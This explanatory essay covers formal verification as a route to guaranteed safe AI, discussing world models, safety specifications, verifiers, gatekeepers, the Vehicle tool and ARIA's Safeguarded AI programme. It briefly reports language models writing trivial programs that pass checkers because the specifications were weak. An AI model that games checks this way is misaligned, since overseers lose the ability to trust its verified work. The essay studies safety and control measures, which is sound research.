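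Most solutions in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines of code, while seL4 has thousands. The success rate fell as solutions got longer, and the parts of a large program such as seL4 also depend on one another. The results show that language models can prove small programs correct, but proving a kernel correct is much harder.

### Two plans for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and *Provably safe systems* would combine these designs into protection against much more powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a guarantee needs three parts:

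- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it does not

In the braking example, the world model consists of the stationary obstacle and the limits on braking and acceleration. The specification is that the distance to the obstacle never reaches zero, and the short proof serves as the verifier.

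Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part. World models range from learned simulators that nobody can inspect to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. They rate verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and a strong guarantee requires at least level 8.

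An imperfect world model weakens the guarantee in a way that can be calculated. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system that someone has proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A monitor that runs ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour of driving. Even if ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is about 96%, which would be unacceptable for a car.

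The two papers give neural networks different roles. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow any network in the finished system, however opaque, as long as either the system or each of its outputs passes the verifier. Networks could also help to write the world model, or define terms in the specification that people find hard to define, such as "pedestrian". If a network defines a term, the guarantee depends on that network having learned the right concept.

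Tegmark and Omohundro would use networks to discover algorithms, write programs and search for proofs, but they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be networks. They argue that the advantage of networks is that they learn well, and that this advantage ends when training ends. An AI could then write what it has learned as conventional code, or researchers could extract it from the network by mechanistic interpretability. People would write the specifications with the help of AI, a small checker would verify the proofs, and formal models of the hardware and of an attacker's abilities would replace a general world model.

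They also argue that a system without a safety proof is dangerous because, by Gödel's completeness theorem, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how. This is right in principle for a finite, fully described system, because checking every possible case is itself a proof. But such a proof may be far too long to produce, so the lack of a known proof does not show that the property can be violated. The design argument makes the same mistake when it infers a bad design from a missing proof.

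### Proofs about the physical world

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for these guarantees. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but their proof covered only faults in the program, not a torn parachute or a defective transistor. Drones and DNA synthesizers come without proof that they will do no harm, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

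DNA is an especially hard case, because being certain that an unfamiliar sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell stripped down to a minimal set of genes, and a human body contains about 36 trillion much more complicated cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of it to start from.

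Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this. They accept that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, they suggest a world model that allows a range of behaviours, so the proof has to hold for all of them. They also say every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

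They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan only has to work along the path its maker has chosen, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

Their case is stronger for narrow requirements, such as a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain known pathogens. A program can compare each order with a list, and engineers could prove that it never approves a match. The proof would not cover a new pathogen, or a known one that someone orders in pieces and assembles later. In software, too, it is easier to specify that nobody can log in without a password than that a program does no damage elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered fault in another company's database, and nobody can list undiscovered faults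 in a specification.

### Will verified software be good enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of Hypothesis, makes a different objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will keep using networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with the risks. He also expects that people will not be content with AI that only builds tools. Anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

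Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a trained network with verified software should not reduce performance, but there is little evidence for this yet. A trained network is already a program, and rewriting its multiplications in another language would not make it easier to verify. The new program would need parts that people or proof tools can reason about separately. Gao and colleagues found that identifying such parts is slow even in language models trained to be understandable. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need at least human-level general intelligence to turn everything it has learned into code.

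### Joining two proofs

If a network stays in the system and no monitor can override it, engineers need to connect a proof about the network to a proof about the surrounding program. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this the "embedding gap" in *Vehicle*.

Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its distance from the centre of the road with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and its output c changes the car's sideways speed. The car must never leave the road as long as the wind changes by no more than 1 unit per time step. The proof has three parts:

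1. With the proof assistant Agda, they prove that the car stays on the road with any controller that meets one condition: if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then c + 2x − y lies between −1.25 and 1.25.
2. The program scales the readings before it passes them to the network, so that −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. If x′ and y′ are the scaled readings, then x = 8x′ − 4 and y = 8y′ − 4. The condition becomes that c + 16x′ − 8y′ lies between 2.75 and 5.25 whenever x′ and y′ are between 0.09375 and 0.90625.
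3. The verifier Marabou checks that the trained network meets the scaled condition.

The embedding gap is in the second part. Network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary code that prepares a network's inputs. Proof assistants cannot handle large networks, and the largest that anyone has verified entirely inside one has a few hundred neurons. Engineers therefore usually write the requirement three times, once for the training software, once for the verifier and once for the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the versions agree. If they forgot the scaling in one version, they could end up with a valid proof of the wrong condition.

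With the Vehicle tool, engineers write the requirement once, in metres, and a compiler translates it into all three forms. They still have to trust the compiler and Marabou, and *SoundnessBench* has exposed bugs in Marabou. The method also needs a formula that connects the network's inputs with the quantities in the requirement. Such a formula is easy to write for two sensor readings, but nobody has one that turns "the car is three metres from the centre" into a condition on a camera's pixel values.

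### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA first planned to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

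Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, gives two reasons for changing course. AI had progressed faster than expected, which led ARIA to move £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* reported Dalrymple's view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

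The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Until July 2026 the agency invited proposals from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and from teams that would try to break them. Ammann argues that the work is urgent because AI agents produce software much faster than anyone can check it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

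The programme is due to end in 2027. Its new focus is closer to seL4 than to the original plan, since specifying what a secure software component must do is much easier than specifying what an AI is allowed to do to the world.

### Does the difficulty move into the specification?

Hatfield-Dodds says that guaranteed safe AI has only moved the problem "around a bit", because the guarantee is only as good as the world model. He would rather people study directly which threats they face. Ammann agrees about where the difficulty goes. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to examine carefully.

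Moving the difficulty can still be worthwhile. The specification for adding binary numbers fits on a few lines, and a person can check it without reading the program or the proof. seL4's specification is also shorter and simpler than its C code. In such cases the specification is the easiest part to get right, and a proof means people don't have to check the rest.

A self-driving car gains less from this approach. The rule against hitting anything is short, but the world model and sensors needed to apply it are hard to verify. If the car recognises pedestrians with a neural network, the safety of the whole system depends on a network whose correct behaviour nobody can fully specify. A verified monitor still reduces the number of ways the car can fail.

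The main problem in verifying that a chatbot won't give harmful advice is specifying harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a robust definition would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. They also warn that a simpler definition may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail when a powerful AI optimises for it. Bursuc and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when language models wrote trivial programs that passed the checker because the specifications were weak.

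The same results strengthen the design complaint for conventional software. Engineers could once reply that a proof like seL4's was too much work. If language models make such proofs easy to produce, that excuse will no longer hold for programs that people know how to specify.
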